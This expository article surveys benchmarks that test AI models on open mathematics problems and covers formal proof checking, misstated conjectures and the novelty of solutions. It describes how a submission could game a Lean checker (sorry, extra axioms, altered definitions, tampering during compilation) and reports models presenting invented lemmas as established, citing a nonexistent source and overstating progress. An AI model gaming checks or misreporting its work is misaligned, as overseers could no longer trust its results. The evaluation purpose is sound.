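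The full system also attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures* and resolved nine. One of them, problem 125, concerns the set of whole numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1 and the set whose base 4 digits are all 0 or 1. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether the sums of a number from each set have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to $N$ once $N$ is large enough. The system proved that they don't, because the share gets arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily large values of $N$. The proof relies on powers of 3 that nearly equal powers of 4.

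The system's result of nine out of 353 may overstate how many problems it settled. The nine statements come from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those as unambiguously resolved. In two of the other three, the system proved some parts or a variant but left the main question open. The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem also excludes spending on the statements it failed to prove.

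The basic version later solved the same nine statements. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on the two hardest, but about half as much on most of the others. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two only on statements the full system had already solved, which favoured the full system and makes the simpler design's performance notable.

The failures show why a complete formal proof is worth requiring. In many of the best partial proofs, the system left one lemma unproved that restated the conjecture in slightly different words, even when the prompt prohibited this. Other partial proofs depended on lemmas that the system had invented but presented as established results. A reader might overlook either fault in a written proof, but in Lean the missing step still contains `sorry`.

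### OEIS Open

Adamczewski tested general-purpose language models on the same 492 conjectures, using a plain agent. The model had a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed how much time and money it had left. It could run Lean, SageMath and Python but had no internet access. An attempt ended when the model resolved the conjecture, reached its spending limit or had worked for 72 hours.

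With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the full set (147 conjectures), GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Successful attempts cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. Adamczewski also drew a random subset of 100 conjectures, called OEIS Open Lite, and raised the limit to $200. Scores on this subset ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Fable 5, and the previous generation of models was a few points behind both.

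A plain agent thus resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per solution. Adamczewski takes this as a sign that it may be better to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to work. The comparison can't separate the agent's effect from the model's, though, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

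The tests on the 100 conjectures are more direct evidence, because they varied the agent and kept the model fixed. One variant let models search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Another gave them subagents and a persistent memory. Neither improved the scores, but with only 100 conjectures, a gain of a few points would be hard to detect. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention, so the papers may have contained little about them.

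Some of the solutions needed a lot of computation. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that the numbers $2^k - k$, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, always give every possible remainder on division by $n$ before $k$ reaches $2(p_n - 1)$, where $p_n$ is the $n$th prime. A model disproved this at a cost of \$56 with the example $n = 550{,}172$. The remainder 63,945 does not appear for any $k$ up to 17,135,926, which is at least $2(p_n - 1)$.

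### FrontierMath Erdős

The mathematical significance of the OEIS conjectures is uncertain, since Gemini selected them and was instructed to leave out famous ones. Bloom himself selected the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* from the 652 still open on his website. He looked for those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He had previously criticised using the whole website as a benchmark, because many of its problems were obscure and could be solved by simple variations on known techniques.

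The final list has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Bloom tried to make them independent, so that solving one would not immediately solve another. The three Hadwiger–Nelson conjectures are the exception, because a proof of any one would disprove the other two. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which different pairs always have different sums. A single new idea could conceivably solve several of these seven.

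*Formal Conjectures* supplied 50 of the Lean statements. Where it had more than one version of a problem, Bloom picked the version that best represented the problem. AI wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed them. The builders are not Lean experts and were looking for more reviewers at the launch, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Each model could try each conjecture once, spending up to $300 and working for up to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, with two solutions. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. One of Astra's solutions concerned infinite graphs that are very nearly bipartite, meaning that two colours are almost enough to give linked points different colours. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however close to bipartite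 its finite parts were. Astra proved that three colours suffice if the finite parts are close enough. That proof cost $218, and the other, about the prime factors of sums, cost $247.

Astra almost scored three, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded one solution after they recalculated the cost of every attempt and found that it had really cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software had used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. A budget in dollars makes sense for readers who want to know what a solution costs, but a price cut can then raise a model's score without any change in the model.

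The excluded solution was a disproof of problem 1, the sample problem from *UnsolvedMath* about $n$ whole numbers up to $N$ whose subsets all have different sums. Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem" and conjectured that $N$ must be at least some fixed multiple of $2^n$. The powers of 2 from 1 to $2^{n-1}$ show that $N = 2^{n-1}$ is large enough, and the best construction before 2026 reduced $N$ to about $0.22 \times 2^n$. Astra proved that $N/2^n$ can be made as small as desired by taking $n$ large enough. No single set of numbers could refute the conjecture, so a program that tests submitted sets could not have verified the disproof. Astra's proof also does not specify how large $n$ has to be.

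Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved the problem about nearly bipartite graphs in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. A second official run could therefore easily give a slightly different score.

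By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs that month, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits to an internal model. The count combines everyone's successes, regardless of cost, so it is not a score. The models that Epoch AI had tested by then had published knowledge cutoffs no later than June, so they could not have learned these solutions in training. For later models, testers can leave out the problems solved before those models' cutoffs and compare all models on the rest.

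### What a proof checker guarantees

A model can write Lean code that compiles without proving the conjecture. The file might contain `sorry`, assume the conjecture as an axiom, or prove an easier statement with the same name. It might also change a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Lean files can run code while they compile, so a submission could try to tamper with the result of the check.

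OEIS Open used the checker SafeVerify, and *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Comparator, maintained by the organisation that develops Lean. Both check that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. They also run the whole proof through Lean's kernel again in a separate environment that the model cannot reach, so any changes the model made to its own copy of Lean have no effect.

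If a submission passes, it proves exactly the statement in the trusted copy, and nobody has to read the proof to know this. Users still have to trust the kernel, the checker, the separation between the two environments, and the Lean statement itself. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise.

The choice of checker slightly changed the results of OEIS Open. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, which rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The number of solved conjectures fell from 147 to 144.

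### Gaps in the library and the burden of formalisation

A conjecture is eligible only if someone can state it with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. This excludes or discourages a lot of mathematics. In *Formal Conjectures*, 62% of the statements are labelled number theory, 31% combinatorics, and 2% algebraic geometry. Contributors' interests explain part of this imbalance, since the Erdős problems and the OEIS supply most of the statements. The repository fills some of the gaps with 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks.

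Mathlib also lacks many theorems, which can make a proof hard to formalise even when the statement is simple. A written proof can cite a known theorem, but a Lean proof has to include a proof of any theorem missing from the library. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depended on a deep result that nobody had formalised. A model that found the same argument during a $300 attempt would probably have used up its budget before finishing the Lean proof, and would have scored the same as if it had found nothing.

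Tests on known theorems give some idea of how much formalisation holds models back. *Formal Conjectures* has a second frozen set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest textbook results and supporting statements. Claude Opus 5 proved 39% in a single reply and 68% when it could use Lean as it worked. At least four of the statements are unprovable as written, but even excluding those, Opus 5 did not prove more than a quarter of the set.

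Newer models are much better at formalisation. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports November results on Autoform-Hard, a set of 56 research-level formalisation tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol completed 48 each. One task was a theorem from 2006 whose published proof depends on results that Lean's library lacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra found a different proof that avoided them. Formalisation is therefore less of an obstacle for these models than for those that took the first *FrontierMath Erdős* test. It still uses part of the budget, and a proof that depends on a large unformalised theory could still exceed it.

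Some valuable results earn no credit. If a model proved that a conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem that nobody expects to be solved soon, mathematicians would often regard the matter as closed for now, but OEIS Open and *FrontierMath Erdős* would count the attempt as a failure. A reduction earns credit only if it is the statement to be proved. In one OEIS item, for example, Sun conjectured that a certain pattern among primes would imply Goldbach's conjecture and two other statements about primes, and a model proved this implication for $4.

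Partial progress earns no credit either. If Astra had only reduced the 0.22 in problem 1 to 0.2, specialists would have been interested, but the conjecture would have remained open. HorizonMath can reward this kind of improvement because some of its problems require only a better bound.

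## Does the rewritten problem ask what its author asked?

A model can prove the statement it was given without answering the question the mathematician had in mind. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, warns that proving an encoded or weakened statement doesn't by itself settle the intended conjecture.

Rewritten problem statements go wrong in three ways. Some lack a definition, so nobody can attempt them without the paper. Some are complete but differ from the problem the author posed. Others accurately reproduce a loosely worded source.

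A missing definition is the easiest fault to notice. One rewritten problem in ResearchMath-14K is about two quantities, $s(G)$ and $Q(G)$, from a "standard recursive process" for graphs, but doesn't describe the process.

A rewritten problem can be stated completely and still be the wrong question. If the rewriting agent had dropped the condition "without conjugate points" from the problem about two geodesics, the text would still define every term and end in a clear question, but the answer would be an easy "no". One counterexample is a horn that gets thinner forever, closed at its wide end by a rounded cap. Two geodesics can come in from the thin end, meet at the top of the cap and run back out, so the distance between them shrinks to 0 in both the past and the future.

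### Two audits of ResearchMath-14K

Son and colleagues checked for missing context first with a language model and then with people. GPT-5.5 judged whether a trained mathematician could understand the task from the text alone in 500 randomly chosen records. It accepted 67.2% of the first extractions and 94.2% of the refined statements. Refinement fixed 142 of the 164 faulty extractions but introduced gaps in 7 that had been fine. That left 29 faulty statements, a rate that would mean about 800 in the full collection. These figures rest on the judgement of GPT-5.5 alone, which had also extracted the problems, although a different model had refined them.

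Four doctoral students in mathematics carried out the human review. Each received about 1,000 problems from their own field and chose some that felt familiar, earning $26 per review. They judged each statement from the position of a specialist who could consult standard references but not the source paper. They rated its notation, terminology, assumptions and goal, and whether it referred to anything absent from the text. Of the 138 reviews, 115 (83.3%) gave top marks on all five, and four gave the lowest mark on at least one.

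The choice of familiar problems probably raised these marks. One student, a number theorist, wrote 99 of the reviews, and without paired reviews there is no way to estimate how often two reviewers would agree. The bigger limitation is that the students did not check the statements against the source papers, so the geodesic problem could have earned full marks even without its crucial condition.

Five reviews still identified specific errors. One statement called a complex Lie group a compact real one, and another presented two conditions as equivalent when they are not. In a problem about negatively curved manifolds, the choice between a strict and a weak inequality affects whether the question is already settled. The reviews don't make clear whether the agents introduced these errors or copied them from the papers.

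### Counterexamples the authors probably meant to exclude

When Jenne and colleagues gave GPT models 200 conjectures from OpenConjecture, the models proposed 70 counterexamples. Some were suspiciously simple. A model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. In another reply, a model offered a graph with one vertex as a "literal counterexample". In many replies, the model explained that its example refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, then suggested an amendment that would rule the example out. Jenne and colleagues suspect that, in at least some cases, the amended version is what the conjecture's authors meant.

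The researchers looked through the counterexamples themselves, then had a new instance of the model that produced each one classify it. They counted only counterexamples that had passed an LLM check for correctness. In the first two of three rounds, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that a specialist would routinely try, and the rest were standard constructions. A stronger model then attempted the remaining conjectures and found six more counterexamples, five of which were rated nontrivial modifications of known examples.

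The reviewing model also judged whether the authors had plausibly excluded the case without saying so. Jenne and colleagues report that it attributed "a significant portion" of the counterexamples from the first two rounds to imprecise wording. In one review, it concluded that a geometric conjecture lacked a hypothesis. In another, it flagged a possible difference in conventions between the counterexample and the conjecture.

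No expert checked these classifications, and a simple counterexample can be legitimate. The proposed counterexamples included the cycle and the complete graph on five vertices. If an author never tested a conjecture on small graphs, a five-vertex graph may refute it. Jenne and colleagues point out that nobody has seriously attempted some published conjectures. Often only the author can say whether such a counterexample is legitimate.

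Giving the model more context does not reliably fix this. In the first round, the model had the whole paper and instructions to interpret the conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. For the later rounds, another model extracted the relevant definitions and assumptions. An LLM review often found these extracts insufficient, even after Jenne and colleagues revised the prompt and tried stronger models. Some assumptions were in the paper's introduction, and others were not in the paper at all because specialists take them for granted.

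### Errors in Lean statements

Lean normally refuses to compile a file that contains an undefined term, so a formal statement rarely lacks a definition. It can still ask the wrong question. *Formal Conjectures* sorts the 291 misformalisations that its maintainers have corrected by where the fault arose:

| Origin | Fault | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Misused syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket in Erdős problem 1054 |
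| Translation into Lean | Misunderstood how Lean represents an object | 103 | A definition of polynomials with odd coefficients that no polynomial satisfies |
| Translation into Lean | Misstated a condition or quantifier | 140 | Erdős problem 944 required a suitable graph on any given set of vertices, not just on some set |
| Source | Left a convention unstated | 23 | Ben Green's problem 58 omitted "for large $N$" |
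| Source | Changed in retelling | 15 | Erdős problem 918 changed "at most countably many colours" to "exactly" |
| Source | Contained a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős problem 728 omitted an upper bound |

Translation accounts for 87% of the cases. In the example about polynomials, a contributor required every coefficient to be odd. But Lean assigns a polynomial a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial could meet the requirement, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true.

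Green's problem concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and $N$, each with at least $N^{0.49}$ members. The question is whether there must be a member of one set and a member of the other whose sum is composite. The Lean version covered every $N$ from 1 upwards, which makes it false, because when $N = 1$ both sets are $\{1\}$ and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

These counts include only errors that somebody noticed, so they don't give an error rate. Errors caused by missing an unstated convention are probably undercounted, because they are harder for a Lean expert from another field to recognise than a wrong bracket.

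The maintainers' audit of their frozen set of 100 solved and supporting statements comes closer to measuring how often mismatches occur. It found 14 statements that did not match their source, despite the human review. Seven were valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The maintainers treat 14% as a lower bound. Half the set was simpler supporting material, so the rate among open research problems could well be higher.

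Not every error affects the result. The first Lean version of Erdős problem 124 mistakenly included an extra hypothesis, but Aristotle, a theorem prover made by Harmonic, found a proof that did not use it.

### Ambiguous questions

A translator can't be faithful to a question that has several meanings. One example is the first part of Erdős problem 741, which concerns a set $A$ of whole numbers for which the sums of two members have positive density. The question is whether $A$ can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density.

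The density of a set is the value that its share of the whole numbers up to $N$ approaches as $N$ grows. For some sets the share never settles. The share of numbers with an even number of digits, for example, swings between about 9% and 91%. Such a set has different lower and upper densities, here about 9% and 91%. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, a page of *Formal Conjectures*, has a separate Lean statement for each reading.

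The answer depends on which kind of density is meant. In tests by Tsoukalas and colleagues, AlphaProof Nexus disproved the version that requires an exact density and proved the version with upper density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the version with lower density is still open. A benchmark could therefore list the same English sentence as false, true or unsolved.

Erdős problem 728 was ambiguous because a condition was missing. It concerns whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. Both $a$ and $b$ must be larger than $\varepsilon n$, and $a+b$ must exceed $n$ by more than $C \log n$. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, $a = b = n$ works when $n$ is large, since both products are then $n!\,n!$. The corrected version also caps $a+b-n$ at a slightly larger multiple of $\log n$.

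*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the website's wording of the problem was still vague on 4 January 2026, when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle. Two days later, Aristotle formally proved the version that mathematicians now believe was intended.

Even the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, has led to such a dispute. Its official description offers four alternatives, two of which allow a smooth external force on the fluid. OpenAI proved those two. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that the version without a force is more interesting and probably much harder, and mentions a dispute over whether the Lean statement captures the informal problem. A benchmark that followed the official text would count OpenAI's proofs as a success, although some specialists think they don't address the question that matters.

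### How builders catch these errors

A sanity check would have exposed the faulty definition of odd coefficients, because nobody could have proved that $x + 1$ satisfies it. That kind of check would not have caught the missing "for large $N$" in Green's problem, because every definition there was correct.

Automated provers can catch that kind of omission, since $N = 1$ gives an easy disproof. They help much less when an error makes a problem harder or impossible, because their failure looks the same as failure on any other open problem. The faulty statement then stays in the test as an item that no model can solve.

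*OpenFrontiers* includes a separate benchmark of 200 problems with Lean statements, 110 of them solved in 2026 and 90 still open. Two reviewers checked each statement. One compared it with the source clause by clause, and the other looked for a loophole that would make it easy to prove or refute. After repairs to 22 statements, both reviewers passed 139, one raised a minor issue with 38, and both raised minor issues with 23.

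AI agents did all these reviews, and agents had also helped write the statements, so a misunderstanding the agents share could pass both reviews. The builders have independent support for 50 of the solved problems, where they used public proofs or recomputed examples to confirm the known answer against the Lean statement. They have no comparable check for the open problems.

Another round of review, which tried to overturn new candidates, rejected a Lean version of Vaught's conjecture. The conjecture says that a complete theory in a countable logical language has either at most countably many countable models, up to isomorphism, or as many as there are real numbers. The Lean version stated this purely in terms of sizes of infinity. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between countable infinity and the number of real numbers, so it immediately implies the Lean version. Lean's axioms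 cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, so no AI model could have disproved that version, even if the conjecture specialists care about were false.

When a problem has several readings, a benchmark's builders must choose one or include them all. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom usually chose the hardest reading. This makes an easy success less likely, but it relies on one person's judgement and may lower scores. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to state every reading separately. That keeps the ambiguity visible, but testers must then avoid counting a solution to the easiest reading as a solution to the problem.

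Builders also inspect solutions. If a model proves an open problem in *OpenFrontiers*, the builders freeze that item and review its statement, because they consider an error in the statement more likely than new mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* likewise requires a manual inspection of every result on an open conjecture. These inspections protect against false successes, but they don't reveal items that a faulty statement has made impossible to solve.

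### Original wording or a rewrite?

A problem's original wording is often unusable without the paper it comes from, and benchmark builders can't always find the original. *OpenFrontiers* left the Tu–Deng conjecture out of its most carefully selected subset partly because the benchmark's builders knew the original only through later papers.

Models should receive the rewritten problem, since rewriting supplies most of the missing context, but whoever checks a solution should also have the original passage. ResearchMath-14K makes this possible because each record contains both the extracted text and the rewritten statement. Its audits don't measure how often the two versions differ in meaning, and a wrong condition is more dangerous in a fluent rewrite than in an obviously incomplete fragment.

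The best way to check a rewritten problem would be to ask the person who posed the original. OpenConjecture is a good place to start because its conjectures are recent and most of the authors should be easy to reach. A researcher could send 300 authors the rewritten version of their conjecture and ask whether solving it would answer their original question. If 6% said no, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The researcher should deliberately remove a condition from some of the versions to test how carefully the authors read them.

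The same researcher could show authors the counterexamples that models have proposed and ask which ones count. Before seeing them, the authors should write down any cases they meant to exclude, because afterwards they may be tempted to say, for example, that they never meant to include the trivial group. Erdős died in 1996, so for his problems benchmark builders will still have to rely on his papers and on specialists such as Bloom.

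## Is the problem still open, and is the answer new?

In 1958 Erdős, Herzog and Piranian asked whether, for every polynomial $f$ with leading coefficient 1, the set of complex numbers $z$ with $|f(z)| \le 1$ has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no, using an example whose projections are all longer than 2.386. Thomas Bloom's website still listed the question as open in October 2025, as problem 1043.

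An "open" label reflects what somebody knew on a certain date. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies from OpenAI, explains that on Bloom's website the label roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

### Where solutions hide

Pommerenke dealt with problem 1043 in a side comment between two theorems, and the paper's review in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical reviews, doesn't mention it. Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. Searching by problem number doesn't help either, because Bloom's numbering only dates from 2024.

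Other solutions use different vocabulary from the problem statement. Problem 515 is to determine whether a certain integral involving an entire function $f$ (one given by a power series that converges everywhere) is finite along some path to infinity. A 1984 paper proves a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, whose values at the centre of a circle are never more than their averages around it. The logarithm of $|f|$ is subharmonic, so the theorem solves the problem, but the paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem.

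Some problems were answered in the literature before they were posed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Erdős's problem 333, from 1980, follows immediately from a theorem he published with Newman in 1977. Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to problem 707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

A list can also mark a problem as solved too early. *OpenFrontiers* removed a Kourovka Notebook problem from its solved set after an audit refuted the claimed solution. OpenAI's October 2026 release made this a larger concern. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the release contained 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. For similar reasons, *The Gold Rush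 in AI4Math* (2026) presents its table of open-problem claims in AI-assisted papers as evidence of what people claim, not as a definitive count of solved problems.

### How collections decide what is open

For ResearchMath-14K, Son and colleagues relied on their agent's search of up to ten later papers. This search should find an ordinary follow-up paper. It would probably miss the solution to problem 515, because that solution doesn't mention the question, and it can't find a solution older than the source. Ten papers may also be too few. For example, problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Graham that poses many other problems and has about 700 citations.

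*OpenFrontiers* instead repeats the status each source gives for a problem, with a date. For example, its record for Erdős problem 7 gives the status as open on 8 September 2026. The 46% of records that it labels "unassessed" come mostly from old workshop lists, which don't cover what happened after the workshop. Another 51% are labeled "open" only because the source listed them as open.

Marking a problem "unassessed" is more honest than guessing, but it leaves the search to anyone who wants to use the problem in a test. The agent's verdict saves them that work, although they can't easily tell how thorough its search was.

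A third approach is to publish failed searches. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have posted notes on the website saying that GPT-5 or another model looked for a solution to a given problem and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a note a "soft certificate" that the literature is unlikely to contain a solution. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the search finds a solution when one exists. A benchmark builder could measure this by running the same search on problems with known but obscure solutions, while blocking recent pages that mention those solutions.

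### The ten "unsolved" problems of October 2025

On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke next wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten such problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

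Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing references that solved the problems. The post has since been deleted.

The researchers gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. The researchers saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. It also contributed a new idea on problem 848 that, combined with suggestions people had posted on the website, settled the problem.

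If a builder had turned the website into a benchmark that September and let models search the web, these ten solutions found in the literature could have counted as ten solved open problems. Checking the proofs would not have caught the mistake, because the proofs were correct.

### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then marked as open. The agent's own checking step passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians graded those:

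| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Correct, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, and already solved in the literature | 9 |
| Correct, and apparently new | 4 |
| Total | 212 |

Nine of the 13 problems already had a published solution. For five of them, the agent found an explicit solution in the literature. For the other four, it worked out a solution itself, and people later found an earlier one. The agent's answers to the remaining four problems seem to be new, though two of them answer only one part of the problem. Feng and colleagues judge that none of these four answers would make a research paper by itself, and they attribute the "open" status of the 13 problems to obscurity rather than difficulty.

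The count of new solutions was once nine. It fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature and found earlier work. No solution was removed because of a mathematical error. The last reduction came after publication, when Wouter van Doorn noticed that the agent's construction for problem 935 matched one he had posted on the page of another Erdős problem on 20 November 2025, less than two weeks before the agent's run. *From Solvers to Research* gives five new solutions and eight literature finds because it relies on the version from before this correction.

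The same survey warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include both problems that were solved and problems whose solutions were found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open.

Problem 397 shows how little a formal proof says about novelty. It asks whether only finitely many products of central binomial coefficients, $\binom{2m}{m}$, are equal to each other when all the values of $m$ are different. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. The first is

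$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50} = \binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}.$$

GPT-5.2 Pro and the prover Aristotle later found the same counterexample. Someone then noticed that the problem was essentially a question from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team, a question that a commenter on a problem-solving forum had called "too easy".

The experts spent longer working out whether a solution was already published and whether it addressed the intended question than they did checking the mathematics. Lean can't help with the first two tasks.

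### Testing models on problems solved in 2026

A recently solved problem can still make a good test item if the model hasn't seen the solution. For this reason, the *OpenFrontiers* benchmark includes 110 solved problems alongside 90 open ones. Its builders included a solved problem only if it had been a public research question before it was solved, the solution settled the question exactly as posed, and they could find no earlier solution.

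The builders tested seven models on 50 of the 200 problems, 40 solved and 10 open. Each agent had one attempt of up to three hours per problem under each of three conditions:

- **Closed-book:** no access to the web or the literature.
- **Frozen retrieval:** search of arXiv, Wikipedia, MathOverflow and the publication index OpenAlex, limited to material public before 6 January 2026, when none of the 40 solutions had appeared.
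- **Live web:** unrestricted search, with every address logged.

A solution counted only if two independent checkers accepted a Lean proof of the correct answer, so a lucky "yes" or "no" earned nothing.

The builders also had to decide which problems each model could fairly be tested on. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and OpenAI's models were involved in 46 of these. A later model from the same company might have learned from such a solution before the public saw it. The builders therefore report a second, "clean" score for each model, which leaves out problems solved by the model's own family and problems with a public solution on or before its training cutoff. If a developer hadn't published a cutoff, the builders used the model's release date.

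Agents often stopped early, so the builders ran everything twice. In the first run, an attempt ended when the agent stopped. In the second, whenever the agent stopped, the software restarted the session and displayed the time left, until the agent submitted a valid proof, ran out of time or stalled.

| Model | Closed-book, first run | Closed-book, continued | Clean score, closed-book, continued | Live web, first run | Live web, continued |
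|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 7 | 4 of 15 | 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 1 of 5 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 2 | 2 of 15 | 4 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 0 | 0 of 19 | 1 | 2 |

Except for the clean scores, the figures are out of 40. Without the web, no agent solved more than seven problems. Searching the older literature didn't help. Across all models and both runs, agents succeeded 28 times closed-book and 25 times with frozen retrieval. All 53 successes came from eight problems, and 44 of them came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions. Agents solved only one of the 21 problems rated most important, and they solved it only once.

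Access to the live web raised the best score to 27, but in 167 of the 181 successful attempts the agent had fetched a published solution. Erdős problem 152, about sums of pairs from a Sidon set, is typical. A prover from Google DeepMind had solved it, and its Lean proof had been public since April. Agents solved the problem in none of 28 attempts without the live web and in 11 of 14 with it. In each of those 11, the agent had first opened the problem's page or the discussion thread that links to the proof.

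These scores still don't measure search alone, because an agent had to turn what it found into a Lean proof of the benchmark's exact statement. No agent managed this for all 40 problems, although 34 had public Lean proofs.

Restarts changed scores most for the agents that had stopped soonest. In the first run, Claude Sonnet 5.5's median closed-book attempt used about 20 seconds of the three hours available. With restarts, its closed-book score rose from 0 to 4, although in most attempts it eventually stalled, repeating that no progress was possible. Its live-web score rose from 6 to 24, so even finding and adapting a published proof took persistence. The open-weight models had mostly worked longer the first time, and their closed-book scores changed by two at most.

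GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 of its 15 clean problems and 3 of the 25 excluded ones, so there is no sign that leaked solutions raised its score. But the excluded problems may have been harder, and the numbers are very small. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out in September, which left it only five clean problems. Two of its three closed-book successes were on excluded problems, and the test can't show whether it worked out the solutions or remembered them.

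The ten open problems also show how quickly a problem's status can change. Both checkers accepted three proofs of "open" problems, all from runs with live web access. The builders report that every open problem an agent solved had a published solution, so at least one of the ten had apparently been solved by the time of the test.

### Retrieval, recombination and new ideas

A model can reach a correct answer by reproducing a published argument, by combining known results in a new way, or by finding an idea that nobody has used before. Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, treat these as parts of a spectrum. Using an open problem rules out only the first, provided the problem really is open.

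Retrieval can be hard to recognise, because a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without naming the source. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 how many parity checks a binary code needs if it is to avoid every clique on $n$ vertices. GPT-5 first argued for about $n$, and cited a forum answer that didn't exist. When challenged, it proved that at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ are needed. They then found a construction showing that this number is enough, and believed they had settled the question. They soon learned that Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his, and in a fresh session GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

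Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism" and searched their agent's logs for signs of it. In problem 1089, which concerns distances between points in high-dimensional space, the agent never opened the 1981 paper containing the answer but repeatedly mentioned its sequel. They think the model very likely absorbed the result in training. In problem 935, van Doorn's matching comment appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the log shows that the agent never opened the page. The agent probably found that construction independently, which is evidence of its ability even though the result wasn't new.

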